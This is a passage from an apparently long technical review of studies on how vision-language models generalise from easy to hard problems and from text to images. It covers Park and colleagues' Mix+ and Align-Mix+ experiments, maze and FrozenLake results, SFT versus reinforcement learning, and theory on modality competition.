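| Row | First picture | Second picture | Third picture |
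|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | Circle, triangle | Triangle, rectangle | Triangle |
| Example 2 | Horizontal line, vertical line | Vertical line, diagonal line | Vertical line |
| Question | Pentagon, circle | Circle, hexagon | ? |

The answer is the option whose only shape is a circle. An option with a pentagon and a hexagon would fit XOR, and every wrong option fits some relation other than AND. A model therefore has to recognise that both examples use AND, even though one is about shapes and the other about lines.

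The exact rule for HARD puzzles is unclear. Park and colleagues write that the three rows use three different attributes, and that every pairing of attribute and relation was held out of training. But they list only two held-out pairings for each relation, so no puzzle can meet both conditions. Their error analysis checks only that the two examples use different attributes, and the puzzles probably follow that rule.

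### Failure in text as well as images

Models trained only on SIMPLE examples, with Text, Image or Mix supervision, solved at most 25% of HARD examples in either modality. On Visual Analogy, models trained on 120,000 text or image examples got every HARD puzzle wrong in the format they had trained on. The models have not learned to solve HARD problems in either modality, so a low score on HARD images is not evidence of modality imbalance on these tasks.

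The mistakes were also similar in the two modalities. On Table Readout, models rarely listed numbers from outside the path, but they left out many of the numbers on it. In one typical answer, the model listed 13 numbers, 12 of them correct, for a path of 29 cells. It left the path, headed straight for the destination and rejoined the path further on. These shortcuts skipped about 15 cells on average, and models trained on text took them too.

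Path length does not fully explain these errors. Models were almost perfect on SIMPLE paths, which average 12 cells, but 56% of their wrong answers on HARD paths contained a mistake before the 12th number. The unfamiliar shape of the path, or the larger number of highlighted cells, seems to have caused errors well before the models passed the path lengths they were trained on.

On Grid Navigation, models had no trouble finding the start and destination, but their main weakness was collecting objects. Even with 240,000 examples, models trained on SIMPLE text or SIMPLE images collected only 50% to 70% of the objects. They also passed through an average of 0.78 obstacles per route with text and 0.67 with images.

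On Visual Analogy, the errors matched the two ways HARD puzzles differ from SIMPLE ones. Models trained on text failed to identify the new pairings in 86.8% of puzzles, and those trained on images in 81.0%. They failed about as often to recognise that the two examples used different attributes.

### Scores from older and newer models

Park and colleagues also tested five models from 2024 without training them on the tasks. All scored 0% on Grid Navigation, even at the SIMPLE level. The best score on Table Readout was 30% for SIMPLE tables and 0.2% for HARD ones. On HARD Visual Analogy, scores ranged from 17.8% to 29.8%, where guessing gives 25%. The scoring was more lenient than for the trained models, requiring only the correct total for a table and the right option for a puzzle.

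These scores do not show how well current models perform. The closest newer tests use mazes, which are simpler than Grid Navigation because they have no objects to collect. *Lost in the Grid* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) asked models for a full route to the exit in one response. *From Pixels to BFS* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) required the shortest route, or a correct statement that no route existed.

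| Mazes solved (%) | Test | From an image | From a text grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Zhang and colleagues | 97.8 | 98.7 |
| GPT-6.1 | Zhang and colleagues | 89.3 | 82.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | Zhang and colleagues | 13.8 | 48.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | Rodríguez Salgado | 96 | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Rodríguez Salgado | 31 | 90 |

The strongest models now solve most mazes of ordinary size from an image but can still fail on large ones. On ten 20 × 20 mazes, GPT-5.5 correctly identified the three that had no route but solved only one of the other seven. It also depends heavily on written reasoning, since it solved only 15 of the 100 standard mazes with reasoning turned off.

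Where the reasoning is visible, Rodríguez Salgado finds that models first write out the maze as a text grid and then search it step by step. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did this even when the prompt told it not to. These models evidently convert images to text without special training for the task. Claude Opus 4.7 scored much higher when given a text grid, which suggests that its main difficulty is producing an accurate one.

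Evidence on tables and analogies is less direct. *TABVERSE* (2026) reports that strong VLMs reliably recover the broad layout of a table from its image but have difficulty with exact cell contents, and that models handle columns better than row and cell positions. *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026) finds that larger and more capable models are more likely to match pictures by an abstract relation than by the objects in them. Its puzzles differ from those in Visual Analogy, so the scores are not comparable.

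### Adding HARD problems as text

Mix+ supervision combines SIMPLE examples in all three forms with HARD examples in text only. For a total of 120,000 examples, Park and colleagues build the training set as follows:

1. Generate 20,000 SIMPLE problems and write each as a Text, an Image and an Image-via-Text example, which gives 60,000 examples.
2. Generate 60,000 HARD problems and write each as a Text example only.
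3. Shuffle the two sets together and train the model on them.

Align-Mix+ adds a short phase before training on the Mix+ data. In this phase, the model trains on 10,000 SIMPLE examples, half Text and half Image-via-Text, so that it practises connecting images to text before it works on HARD problems.

| HARD-image accuracy after 120,000 examples (%) | Table Readout | Grid Navigation | Visual Analogy |
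|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLE examples only | 25 or less | 25 or less | 25 or less |
| Mix+ | 64 | 92 | 35 |
| Align-Mix+ | 76 | 96 | 56 |

Align-Mix+ gets slightly more training from the extra phase, but it still did better than the other method when both had the same total number of examples.

The models had never trained on HARD images, but they had trained on 60,000 HARD problems with full solutions in text. They therefore transferred what they learned from text to images, and did not learn to solve HARD problems from SIMPLE ones alone. The results suggest a way to apply a model's existing text reasoning to images, but they do not help when the model lacks that reasoning in text too.

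Mix+ also leaves a gap between text and image accuracy. With only 30,000 examples, it brought accuracy on HARD text to at least 95% on every task. The gap is small on Grid Navigation and, if the text score held, about 30 points on Table Readout. It is 64 points on Visual Analogy, where the model solved 99.6% of HARD puzzles as text and 35.4% as images.

The errors on Visual Analogy images show what improved. The columns below compare Image supervision, which uses only SIMPLE images, with Mix+.

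| Error rate on HARD images (%) | Image supervision | Mix+ |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the new pairings in the examples | 81.0 | 42.2 |
| Recognising that the examples use different attributes | 80.8 | 23.8 |
| Identifying the relation that the examples share | 34.4 | 0.8 |
| Reading the relevant values in the four options | 32.0 | 65.0 |

Mix+ greatly improved the abstract reasoning but made the reading errors worse. Because overall accuracy still rose, Park and colleagues infer that the task depends more on recognising relations than on reading attributes. That is a fair explanation of the improvement, but the same model made none of these reading errors with text, so reading values correctly from the image seems to be a large part of the remaining problem. The model also sometimes confused the solution formats for shapes and lines and invented sizes, quantities and positions for lines,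 so poor vision does not account for all the remaining errors.

Zhang and colleagues provide independent evidence that a model needs both the reasoning skill and practice at reading the image. They trained only the vision components of Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking on 20,000 questions about boards from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. The model had to identify what was in a cell, locate a cell, or transcribe the board. Its success rate on mazes, which were not in the training data, rose from 13.8% to 67.1%. Since the language backbone did not change, the improvement must have come from better reading of the images.

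The same data did not help Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, which could not apply the game's rules even from text. It learned to locate cells in an image with 100% accuracy, but its accuracy at predicting the result of a single move stayed at 20.7%, about chance. Training it on the rules in text raised its move-prediction accuracy to 98.7% with text boards but only 44.7% with images. The skill it learned in text transferred only partly to images until the model could also read the board.

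Mixing text and image versions of a problem may not be enough. *MIRROR* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on a mixture did worse than on either version alone. The experiment used only one problem, so it is weak evidence, but it fits the poor results of Text+Image supervision on Consecutive Table Readout.

### Does the model convert images internally?

After Mix+ training, the model answers image problems directly and never writes out the image as text unless prompted. Park and colleagues conclude that it has internalised the conversion. One of their experiments provides good evidence that practising conversion improves direct answers. When they replaced the Image-via-Text examples in the first phase of Align-Mix+ with ordinary Image examples, accuracy on 100 HARD images fell from 76% to 52% on Table Readout and from 66% to 19% on Visual Analogy.

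The researchers checked whether direct answers are as good as answers with a written conversion. They ran the transcription test described earlier on six models, starting each response with the word "Convert". Some of these runs began with a text warm-up, a short phase of text-only training that updates only the language backbone.

| 500 HARD images | Direct answer (%) | After written conversion (%) | Conversions correct (%) |
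|---|---|---|---|
| Table Readout, Mix+ | 73.2 | 96.6 | 99.2 |
| Table Readout, Align-Mix+ | 87.6 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| Table Readout, warm-up and Align-Mix+ | 86.2 | 97.8 | 99.4 |
| Visual Analogy, Mix+ | 35.4 | 51.8 | 47.0 |
| Visual Analogy, warm-up and Mix+ | 55.2 | 62.8 | 49.0 |
| Visual Analogy, warm-up and Align-Mix+ | 73.6 | 70.2 | 49.6 |

The Table Readout models trained on 240,000 examples in the main phase and the Visual Analogy models on 120,000.

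If the model had fully internalised the conversion, writing it out should add little. After Mix+, writing it out still added 23 points on Table Readout and 16 on Visual Analogy, so the model had only partly internalised it. Align-Mix+ reduced the gain on Table Readout to 10 points. The gain disappeared only on Visual Analogy, after both a warm-up and Align-Mix+.

Even that result is ambiguous. Only about half of the written conversions on Visual Analogy were correct, and the mistakes may explain why writing them out didn't help. Direct accuracy also can't show whether the model performs a hidden conversion at all, since it may have just become better at finding the relevant information in the image.

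Park and colleagues describe the models as generally robust to faulty conversions because the models still solved many of the puzzles they had transcribed wrongly. The published figures also let readers calculate the models' accuracy after correct conversions.

| Visual Analogy | Accuracy after a faulty conversion (%) | Accuracy after a correct conversion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mix+ | 44.3 | about 60 |
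| Warm-up and Mix+ | 35.4 | about 91 |
| Warm-up and Align-Mix+ | 63.1 | about 77 |

The model trained with a warm-up and Mix+ was far less accurate after a faulty conversion, so it does not look robust. Some of the difference may arise because puzzles that are hard to transcribe are also hard to solve.

For Mix+ on Visual Analogy, written conversion made answers about 1.7 times as long.

### The role of written reasoning

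Transfer to images depended on the chain of thought. In one set of runs, Park and colleagues removed it from all the Mix+ examples. In another, they removed it gradually, which can teach a model to do the steps internally. They trained the model on full solutions for the first 30% of the examples, on progressively shorter ones for the next 40%, and on answers alone for the last 30%.

| HARD-image accuracy on Visual Analogy (%) | Full chain of thought | Removed gradually | Removed completely |
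|---|---|---|---|
| Mix+ | 35.4 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Warm-up and Mix+ | 55.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Warm-up and Align-Mix+ | 73.6 | 3.4 | 3.6 |

The researchers inspected the answers of models trained without the chain of thought and found that these models treated HARD images as SIMPLE puzzles.

After a warm-up that gradually removed the chain of thought, the model solved 97.8% of HARD text puzzles without writing out its reasoning. But after further training on Mix+ examples without a chain of thought, it solved none of the HARD images. So learning to solve text puzzles without written steps was not enough for the ability to transfer to images. This may be because text and image problems share a long stretch of identical output when the steps are written out, and much less when the output is only a short answer.

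Park and colleagues saw similar results on Table Readout and Consecutive Table Readout. They call their attempts preliminary and do not rule out a more careful way of removing the steps. They also report that even small changes to the wording of the steps can greatly affect transfer to images.

### Stronger text skills and imperfect descriptions

For these tasks, the text warm-up used 10,000 examples, half SIMPLE and half HARD. It was meant to imitate a VLM built on a stronger language model. On Visual Analogy, it raised direct accuracy on HARD images by about 20 points for Mix+ and at least 15 for Align-Mix+. On Table Readout with 240,000 examples, it made almost no difference to Align-Mix+, which scored 87.6% without it and 86.2% with it.

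Increasing the warm-up from 10,000 to 20,000 and 30,000 examples improved the model's performance on HARD text but did not reliably improve its final accuracy on HARD images. The largest warm-up worked best before Mix+, and the smallest worked best before Align-Mix+. A better language backbone may therefore help but not be enough to close the gap between text and images.

Image-to-text conversion also requires a text version of the image, which is easy to produce for a table but not for most photographs. Park and colleagues argue that the text need not be complete, because Mix+ and Align-Mix+ worked on Visual Analogy with descriptions that left out information. For a picture with one circle and two rectangles, the description lists the shape types, colours, sizes, quantities and positions, but not which shape has which colour or position, so nobody could redraw the picture from it.

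This support is weaker than it appears, because the relations apply to the set of values for each attribute, and the description lists exactly those values. Although it omits much of the picture, it includes almost everything needed to solve the puzzle. A caption that leaves out an essential detail would be a harder test. The researchers also tried a complete description in a compact code, which helped Mix+ but hurt Align-Mix+, perhaps because the code was hard to parse.

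### How many HARD examples the methods need

Worked solutions to HARD problems may be scarce outside synthetic tasks, even in text form. Park and colleagues therefore tested smaller sets of HARD problems, repeating the problems to keep the total amount of training the same.

Mix+ lost at least 10 points of accuracy on HARD Table Readout images when trained on half as many distinct problems, each shown twice. Align-Mix+ was much less sensitive to repetition. On Table Readout, it lost no more than 1 or 2 points with 6,000 distinct problems instead of 60,000. On Visual Analogy, its accuracy dropped further only after about three repetitions. It did best on both tasks with three repetitions, so 20,000 distinct HARD problems may be enough.

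Training on all three tasks together improved accuracy on HARD images for Table Readout and Grid Navigation, which both involve moving between neighbouring cells. For Visual Analogy, it stayed level or fell slightly.

### Transfer from images to text

Park and colleagues also reversed the experiment, replacing the HARD text examples in Mix+ with HARD images and testing the model on HARD text. With 240,000 examples, the model reached 86.0% on Table Readout and 85.6% on Visual Analogy.

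| Accuracy on HARD problems in the untrained format (%) | HARD images in training, tested on text | HARD text in training, tested on images |
|---|---|---|
| Table Readout, 120,000 examples | 76.4 | 64 |
| Table Readout, 240,000 examples | 86.0 | 73.2 |
| Visual Analogy, 120,000 examples | 86.4 | 35.4 |

Transfer from images to text was stronger than transfer from text to images, by about 12 points on Table Readout and 51 on Visual Analogy. This conflicts with the view that text is the only good source of reasoning. A model that learns to solve HARD images has to learn both to read them and to reason about them. When it switches to text, the reading becomes easier, especially on Visual Analogy, where the text already lists the values of each attribute. A model that moves from text to images faces a new reading problem.

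These results favour training on worked solutions to HARD images when they are available. After training on 120,000 examples that included HARD images, the model solved 99.4% of new HARD images on Table Readout, compared with 76% for Align-Mix+. Training on HARD problems as text is useful mainly when they are easier to obtain in that form.

Learning from images does not always improve performance on text. *A failure of Imagination* compares VLMs with the text-only models they came from on counting shapes. The VLMs did well when given a picture, but were no better than the text-only models when given line coordinates. General VLM training includes no matched text version of this task, whereas Park and colleagues' models were trained on SIMPLE problems in both formats and learned to convert one into the other. *Seeing to Generalize*, which did find that learning from images helped with text,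 also trained its models on the same task in both formats.

### Results with Qwen2.5-VL

The replication with Qwen2.5-VL was more successful on these tasks than on Consecutive Table Readout. The table below includes Image-via-Text+, which combines HARD text with SIMPLE examples that always convert the image to text first.

| HARD-image accuracy after 60,000 examples (%) | Table Readout | Grid Navigation | Visual Analogy |
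|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, Mix | 10 | 16 | 1 |
| 3B, Mix+ | 86 | 91 | 27 |
| 3B, Align-Mix+ | 91 | 91 | 42 |
| 3B, Image-via-Text+ | 90 | 58 | 48 |
| 7B, Mix | 17 | 12 | 0 |
| 7B, Mix+ | 66 | 85 | 17 |
| 7B, Align-Mix+ | 92 | 58 | 34 |
| 7B, Image-via-Text+ | 88 | 67 | 44 |

Adding HARD text improved accuracy on HARD images for both models on every task. This strongly supports the main finding, since Qwen2.5-VL has a different backbone and image encoder from the Llama-based model.

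The advantage of Align-Mix+ is less consistent. Park and colleagues write that it further improves generalisation, but on Grid Navigation the 7-billion-parameter model scored 58% with Align-Mix+ and 85% with Mix+. With a smaller training set of 30,000 examples, the scores were 36% and 69%. On Table Readout with 30,000 examples, Align-Mix+ lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's score from 78% to 66% but raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 13% to 93%.

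Written conversion did not always help either. Image-via-Text+ beat Mix+ on Table Readout and Visual Analogy but did worse on Grid Navigation with both models. A HARD grid requires a long search, and the researchers limited answers to 2,048 tokens, so transcribing the grid first may have left too few tokens for the search. That would not explain Align-Mix+'s low score, because its answers start directly with the search.

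Some of the variation may come from the training settings. On Grid Navigation and Visual Analogy, the two tasks that needed a lower learning rate for the larger model, the researchers tried two rates and reported the better result. Because the results are so sensitive to these settings, the differences between Mix+ and Align-Mix+ are less certain than the much larger difference between Mix and Mix+.

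### Effects on standard benchmarks

Models trained on these tasks soon lose the ability to give the short answers that most benchmarks require. To test whether the data could still be useful, Park and colleagues mixed it into the 1.8 million general instruction-training examples and trained the VLM again. Some versions included SIMPLE and HARD images with direct solutions, and another included Mix+ data from all three tasks.

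| Benchmark | No synthetic data | 30,000 image examples | 60,000 image examples | 120,000 image examples | 240,000 Mix+ examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU (university-level questions) | 35.4 | 38.2 | 38.8 | 38.7 | 36.3 |
| OCRBench (reading text in images) | 47.3 | 50.9 | 50.4 | 47.0 | 48.2 |
| CharXiv (describing charts) | 30.7 | 28.3 | 35.8 | 31.1 | 34.4 |
| CharXiv (reasoning about charts) | 16.8 | 16.4 | 16.5 | 17.0 | 17.2 |
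| TextVQA (short answers about text in images) | 66.8 | 66.5 | 66.9 | 66.8 | 65.8 |
| MME (yes-or-no questions, total score) | 1529 | 1242 | 1377 | 1376 | 1364 |

The effects were mixed. MMMU scores improved by about 3 points with the image examples, while MME scores fell with every version. Chart descriptions improved by 5.1 points with 60,000 image examples, but got worse with 30,000 and barely changed with 120,000, so the improvement may be partly chance. Reasoning about charts hardly changed. The Mix+ data, the only version with conversion examples, added less than a point on MMMU, so there is little reason to think that practice at transcribing tables, grids and puzzles improves reasoning about ordinary images.

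## Other experiments that train on easier cases and test on harder ones

Few studies train a VLM on easier problems in both text and images and then test it on harder ones in both. Apart from Park and colleagues' study, two come close. *In- and Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs* (Neuhaus, Tanchotikul and colleagues, 2026) uses grid maps, and *Unveiling the Compositional Ability Gap in Vision-Language Reasoning Model* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses questions about shapes. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) also trains in both formats, but its tests change a task's rules or appearance, not its difficulty. *EasyARC* (Unsal and Akkus, 2025) introduces visual puzzles at three levels of difficulty that would suit such an experiment, but it tests only existing models.

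| Study | What changes between training and test | Harder cases in training | Training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Longer reasoning or new combinations | None, or text only (Mix+ and Align-Mix+) | SFT |
| Neuhaus and colleagues | Larger maps and longer routes | None in the main runs | SFT |
| Li and colleagues | Two separately learned skills in one question | None | SFT and reinforcement learning |
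| Chu and colleagues | Rules or appearance | Not applicable | SFT and reinforcement learning |

### Larger maps

Neuhaus and colleagues used FrozenLake, a game in which a player has to cross a grid to reach a treasure without falling into a lake. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 1,000 maps of 3 × 3 to 6 × 6 cells and tested it on maps of 7 × 7 to 10 × 10. In the hardest test, the treasure was at least six rows or columns from the start, further than on any training map.

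The model received each map as an image or as text. One text format drew the map as a grid of characters, and another listed the coordinates of the player, treasure and lakes. The written reasoning described the choice of each move, restated the map after each move, did both, or followed A*, a search procedure that records which cells it has explored and which remain.

| Input | Written reasoning | Training sizes (%) | Larger maps (%) | Larger maps, distant treasure (%) |
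|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | None | 74 | 31 | 1 |
| Text grid | None | 82 | 38 | 1 |
| Coordinates | None | 87 | 60 | 7 |
| Image | Description | 80 | 29 | 3 |
| Text grid | Description | 83 | 39 | 5 |
| Coordinates | Description | 91 | 59 | 9 |
| Text grid | Description and grid | 91 | 59 | 41 |
| Coordinates | Description and coordinates | 95 | 92 | 83 |
| Coordinates | A* | 98 | 89 | 74 |

Neuhaus and colleagues conclude that text-based models consistently outperform image-based ones, but the largest differences come from kinds of reasoning that no image model learned. When the reasoning was the same, both text and image models failed on distant treasures. On larger maps in general, the text grid scored 10 points higher than the image with description reasoning, and coordinates scored 20 points higher than the text grid, so the text format mattered more than the choice between a picture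 and a text grid.

The comparison does not include an image model that writes out coordinates after each move, which would resemble Image-via-Text supervision. The image models also used training settings from an earlier study, so training differed between formats.

Poor reading of small maps does not explain every failure on large ones. The researchers also tested LatentUM, a model that takes an image of the map and generates an internal visual representation after each move. It solved 99% of maps in the training sizes, 27% of larger maps and 4% of those with a distant treasure.

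With coordinates and the combined reasoning format, training on every shortest route for the same 1,000 maps, instead of one route per map, raised accuracy on distant treasures from 83% to 91%. In a version where every map was 10 × 10 and only the distance changed, accuracy rose from 55% to 85%. These gains show that a model can fail on harder cases because it was trained on too few solutions to the easy ones.

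Training on easy cases can also damage an ability the model already has. Working from coordinates, Qwen3.5-2B solved 78% of the larger maps with distant treasures before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on small maps with the combined reasoning format, it solved 50%, although A* reasoning raised its score to 83%. A model that scores low on hard problems after such training may therefore have been able to solve them before.

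Training on text does not guarantee good generalisation either. In the retrieval experiment from *Seeing to Generalize*, the model trained only on text was perfect within its training range of up to eight objects but averaged 37.2% beyond it.

### More objects, more steps and more turns

Accuracy can depend more on the shape of the route than on the size of the map. Neuhaus and colleagues also built maps whose shortest routes require more changes of direction. The A* model, which solved 89% of ordinary larger maps, solved 48% of those that required moves in three directions and 17% of those that required all four. When the shortest route had eight turns, it solved 1%. Even on maps in the training sizes, it solved only 52% of those that required all four directions.

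These models take coordinates as input, so vision did not cause the failures. The failures resemble the errors on HARD Table Readout, where unfamiliar path shapes may also have caused mistakes. Further training on 1,000 small four-direction maps raised accuracy on larger four-direction maps from 17% to 55%, so the model could learn to handle this difficulty when trained on it.

Madan and colleagues found a similar contrast in images. Besides the switch-counting tasks described earlier, they trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B to decide whether an image contained a target letter, such as a red L among red Ts and green Ls. After training with fewer than 10 distracting letters, the model remained accurate with more of them, although it could not reliably count larger numbers of switches. A fine-tuned Qwen3.5 model with 27 billion parameters also failed to generalise to longer sequences in the order-dependent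 switch task.

The study's most realistic task is to find where a curve crosses zero in one of several plots. The training images had up to six plots and up to six crossings per curve. The standard model received the whole image at full resolution. Another version also received close-up crops of the places it chose to inspect. Both learned from the same written solutions.

| Accuracy at finding zero crossings (%) | Whole image | Whole image and close-ups |
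|---|---|---|
| Same range as training | 57.2 | 82.3 |
| 7 to 9 plots | 50.1 | 77.2 |
| 7 to 10 crossings | 32.6 | 67.1 |
| More plots and more crossings | 35.5 | 57.5 |

Without close-ups, extra crossings lowered scores much more than extra plots did. The scoring may understate the problem, because it measures the share of the model's reported crossings that are correct and ignores those it missed. The close-ups improved every score, which suggests that many errors came from limited access to fine detail. But the task has no text version, so the results cannot show whether images make the extra steps harder to learn.

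### Combining skills learned separately

Li and colleagues tested whether a model can combine two skills it has practised only separately. In one task, the model calculates the total area of several shapes with labelled dimensions. In the other, it sees shapes on a grid and identifies the cell containing the shape nearest to a target. The combined task is to calculate the total area of the target and its nearest neighbour. Every task has a text version, which lists the shapes' dimensions or positions.

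The researchers trained the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL on 4,000 examples of each separate task, and used questions that combined the tasks only in the test. They ran the experiment separately with text and with images.

| Accuracy on combined questions (%) | Text, 3B | Text, 7B | Images, 3B | Images, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.4 | 46.4 | 5.8 | 13.0 |
| SFT | 0.6 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 7.2 |
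| Reinforcement learning | 93.0 | 81.2 | 17.4 | 31.2 |

After reinforcement learning, the models trained and tested on text scored 76 and 50 points higher than those trained and tested on images. This is good independent evidence that skills can combine better in text. However, the models already scored 44 and 33 points higher on the text questions before training, so only part of the difference arose during training.

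Weakness in the separate skills does not fully explain the low image scores. After reinforcement learning on images, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 74.6% on areas and 83.2% on positions. If the combined question required success at both, and errors were independent, the expected score would be about 62%:

$$0.746 \times 0.832 \approx 0.62$$

The actual score was 31.2%. Some of the shortfall may come from image size, since the combined images could be up to 1,000 pixels wide, compared with 512 for the separate tasks. The calculation is also rough because the combined question is not simply the two tasks added together. With text, the smaller model scored 82% on positions but 93% on combined questions, perhaps because identifying the nearest shape is easier than giving its exact cell.

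SFT nearly eliminated an ability that the models had in text, even though they did well on each of the two tasks separately. Every training solution followed one of two patterns, so the models may have learned to repeat one of them whenever a question looked familiar.

Li and colleagues also tested whether skills learned only from text carry over to images. After SFT on text, both models scored above 99% on grid positions in text, but only 4.8% and 4.2% on the image version. Reinforcement learning on text barely helped, with image scores of 6.2% and 5.2%. These results agree with those of Park and colleagues for text-only training on visual puzzles.

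Text training was more useful as preparation for training on images. Adding it before reinforcement learning on images raised the smaller model's final accuracy on grid positions from 49.6% to 64.4%. Adding it before SFT on images made little difference, perhaps because SFT already supplies the reasoning steps that a model has to discover during reinforcement learning.

### Captions and rewards for intermediate steps

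To improve how models combine visual skills, Li and colleagues propose RL-Ground, which adds two features to reinforcement learning. The model must describe the image in words before it reasons, and it earns rewards for correct intermediate results, such as the area of a shape or the distance between two shapes.

| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, tested on images (%) | Areas | Positions | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
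| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 74.6 | 83.2 | 31.2 |
| With captions | 87.4 | 84.6 | 28.0 |
| With intermediate rewards | 76.0 | 85.8 | 39.6 |
| RL-Ground (both) | 73.8 | 88.4 | 52.8 |

Captions alone improved performance on the area task but not on the combined questions, so describing an image in words was not enough to make the model combine the two skills. Rewards for intermediate steps helped, and adding captions to them helped more. But these rewards require known answers for the steps as well as the final result, so RL-Ground receives more information than ordinary reinforcement learning. Even with this extra information, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 28 points lower than it did with text and ordinary reinforcement learning.

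### Reinforcement learning against supervised fine-tuning

Chu and colleagues argue that SFT tends to memorise the training task while reinforcement learning finds rules that generalise. In their card game, the model must combine four numbers to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In their navigation task, the model follows instructions through a city, answering with compass directions such as "north" in training and relative ones such as "left" in the test.

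Both tasks have text and image versions. Other tests change only the images, from black cards to red ones or from New York to other cities. Each run started from the same Llama-3.2-Vision-11B model, which had already been trained with some SFT, and continued with either more SFT or reinforcement learning.

| Accuracy after the change (%) | Starting model | More SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
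| New card values, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| New card values, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| New direction words, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| New direction words, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| New card colour, images | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| New cities, images | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

Under the rule changes, reinforcement learning helped about equally in both formats. On cards, it added 3.5 points with text and 3.0 with images, and on navigation it added 11.0 and 9.3. The text-image gap in navigation therefore remained, at about 47 points. The improvement in new cities is much larger, but the scores are consistent with 3, 2 and 14 successful routes out of 18, so this test may be very small.

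The advantage of reinforcement learning also depended on how many times a program could check the model's answer and let it revise. With the same amount of training on the text card game, the improvement was 0.48 points with a limit of one check and 5.99 points with a limit of ten.

On card images, reinforcement learning improved the model's recognition of the cards, while further SFT made it worse. Chu and colleagues suggest that reasoning tokens outnumber those that identify the cards, so SFT may fit the reasoning tokens at the expense of recognition. This could affect any training on long written solutions to image problems, but they did not test this.

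In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) dispute the broader claim using text-only versions of the card game and Sokoban. They trained models with fixed instructions, then in testing showed them new command words while still accepting only the old ones. The models succeeded almost as often as in the original game, so they could still play but were ignoring the new instructions. Varying the instructions during training largely fixed this.

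They also tested models on harder problems, which Chu and colleagues did not. They trained models on 6 × 6 Sokoban boards with one box, then tested them on 10 × 10 boards, boards with two boxes, or both. The harder card games had five cards or larger numbers. Models trained only on answers did much worse on these problems, but written reasoning markedly improved the results. When the instructions were also varied, SFT matched or beat the reinforcement-learning baselines.

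However, the written solutions came from a model that had already trained on each task with reinforcement learning, and the researchers kept only the correct ones. SFT may therefore have taught the model a method that reinforcement learning had found. The FrozenLake results are cleaner evidence that SFT can generalise to harder problems, because programs wrote those solutions.

For images, the evidence favours reinforcement learning more clearly. In *Jigsaw-R1*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained VLMs on pictures cut into two pieces, and the skill carried over to pictures with more pieces. Reinforcement learning generalised better than SFT, and starting with SFT could make later reinforcement learning less effective. Li and colleagues saw the same problem when they mixed the two methods, with scores of only 2.6% and 1.0% on combined image questions. But Chu and colleagues could not get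 reinforcement learning to work without initial SFT, because their base model did not follow the required answer format. So a model may need some SFT if it cannot yet produce answers that a program can check, but SFT may harm a model that already does this.

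## Theory and gradient measurements

The training experiments compare the accuracy of finished models, so they reveal little about how an imbalance arises during training. The earliest theoretical work proves that when a classifier learns from two inputs at once, one may crowd out the other. Newer theory comes closer to VLMs but omits important parts of their training. Park and colleagues measure more directly whether each step of training on SIMPLE images also helps with HARD ones.

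### Why one modality can go unlearned

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Modality Competition*, study a network that receives two inputs, such as a picture and a description, and chooses one of $K$ labels. Each input has its own one-layer encoder, and the network adds up the results only at the end, a design called late fusion. The score for label $j$ is

$$f_j(X) = \sum_{l=1}^{m} \left[\sigma(\langle w_{j,l,1}, X^1 \rangle) + \sigma(\langle w_{j,l,2}, X^2 \rangle)\right]$$

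where $X^1$ and $X^2$ are the inputs, the $w$ vectors are weights, and $m$ is the number of neurons per label for each input. The function $\sigma$ is zero for negative values, rises slowly at first (as a power $q$ of at least 3) and then becomes a straight line.

In the artificial data, each label has its own feature in each modality. This feature is usually strong, but with a small probability $\mu_r$ modality $r$ is "insufficient", meaning that the features of other labels outweigh the correct one. Training starts from small random weights and uses plain gradient descent.

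A network that trains on one modality alone learns its features well, and its error on new data is about $\mu_r$. A network that trains on both also fits the training data perfectly, but for each label it tends to learn the feature from only one modality. If modality $r$ wins with probability $p_r$, the error on new data is about

$$p_1\mu_1 + p_2\mu_2$$

Suppose one modality is insufficient in 2% of examples and the other in 10%, and the network learns the first for 70% of labels and the second for the rest. The error is then about 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 10% = 4.4%, more than twice the roughly 2% error from training on the first modality alone.

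The proof traces this to the first phase of training. Let $\Gamma$ measure how strongly the best-matched neuron responds to a label's feature. With step size $\eta$ and a roughly constant factor $A$, it grows as

$$\Gamma^{(t+1)} \approx \Gamma^{(t)} + \eta A\,(\Gamma^{(t)})^{q-1}$$

Because $q$ is at least 3, a small lead grows rapidly. For example, with $q = 3$, equal factors and very small steps, if one modality starts at 0.0011 and the other at 0.0010, the second has reached only about 0.011 when the first reaches 1. The ratio between them has grown from 1.1 to about 90. The model can then fit the labels using the first modality, so the loss falls and little error remains for the second to learn from. A modality with stronger features is more likely to win, but the weaker one always has some chance because the starting weights are random.

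The theorem is weaker than the paper's wording suggests. It states that a losing encoder, tested alone, has an error of at least $1/K$, which the paper describes as almost random guessing. With 100 labels, that minimum is only 1%, whereas random guessing gives an error of 99%. The paper's experiment with product images and text is stronger evidence of harm. The jointly trained image encoder's accuracy fell to zero on some classes that an image-only network could partly recognise.

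### Modalities that overfit at different speeds

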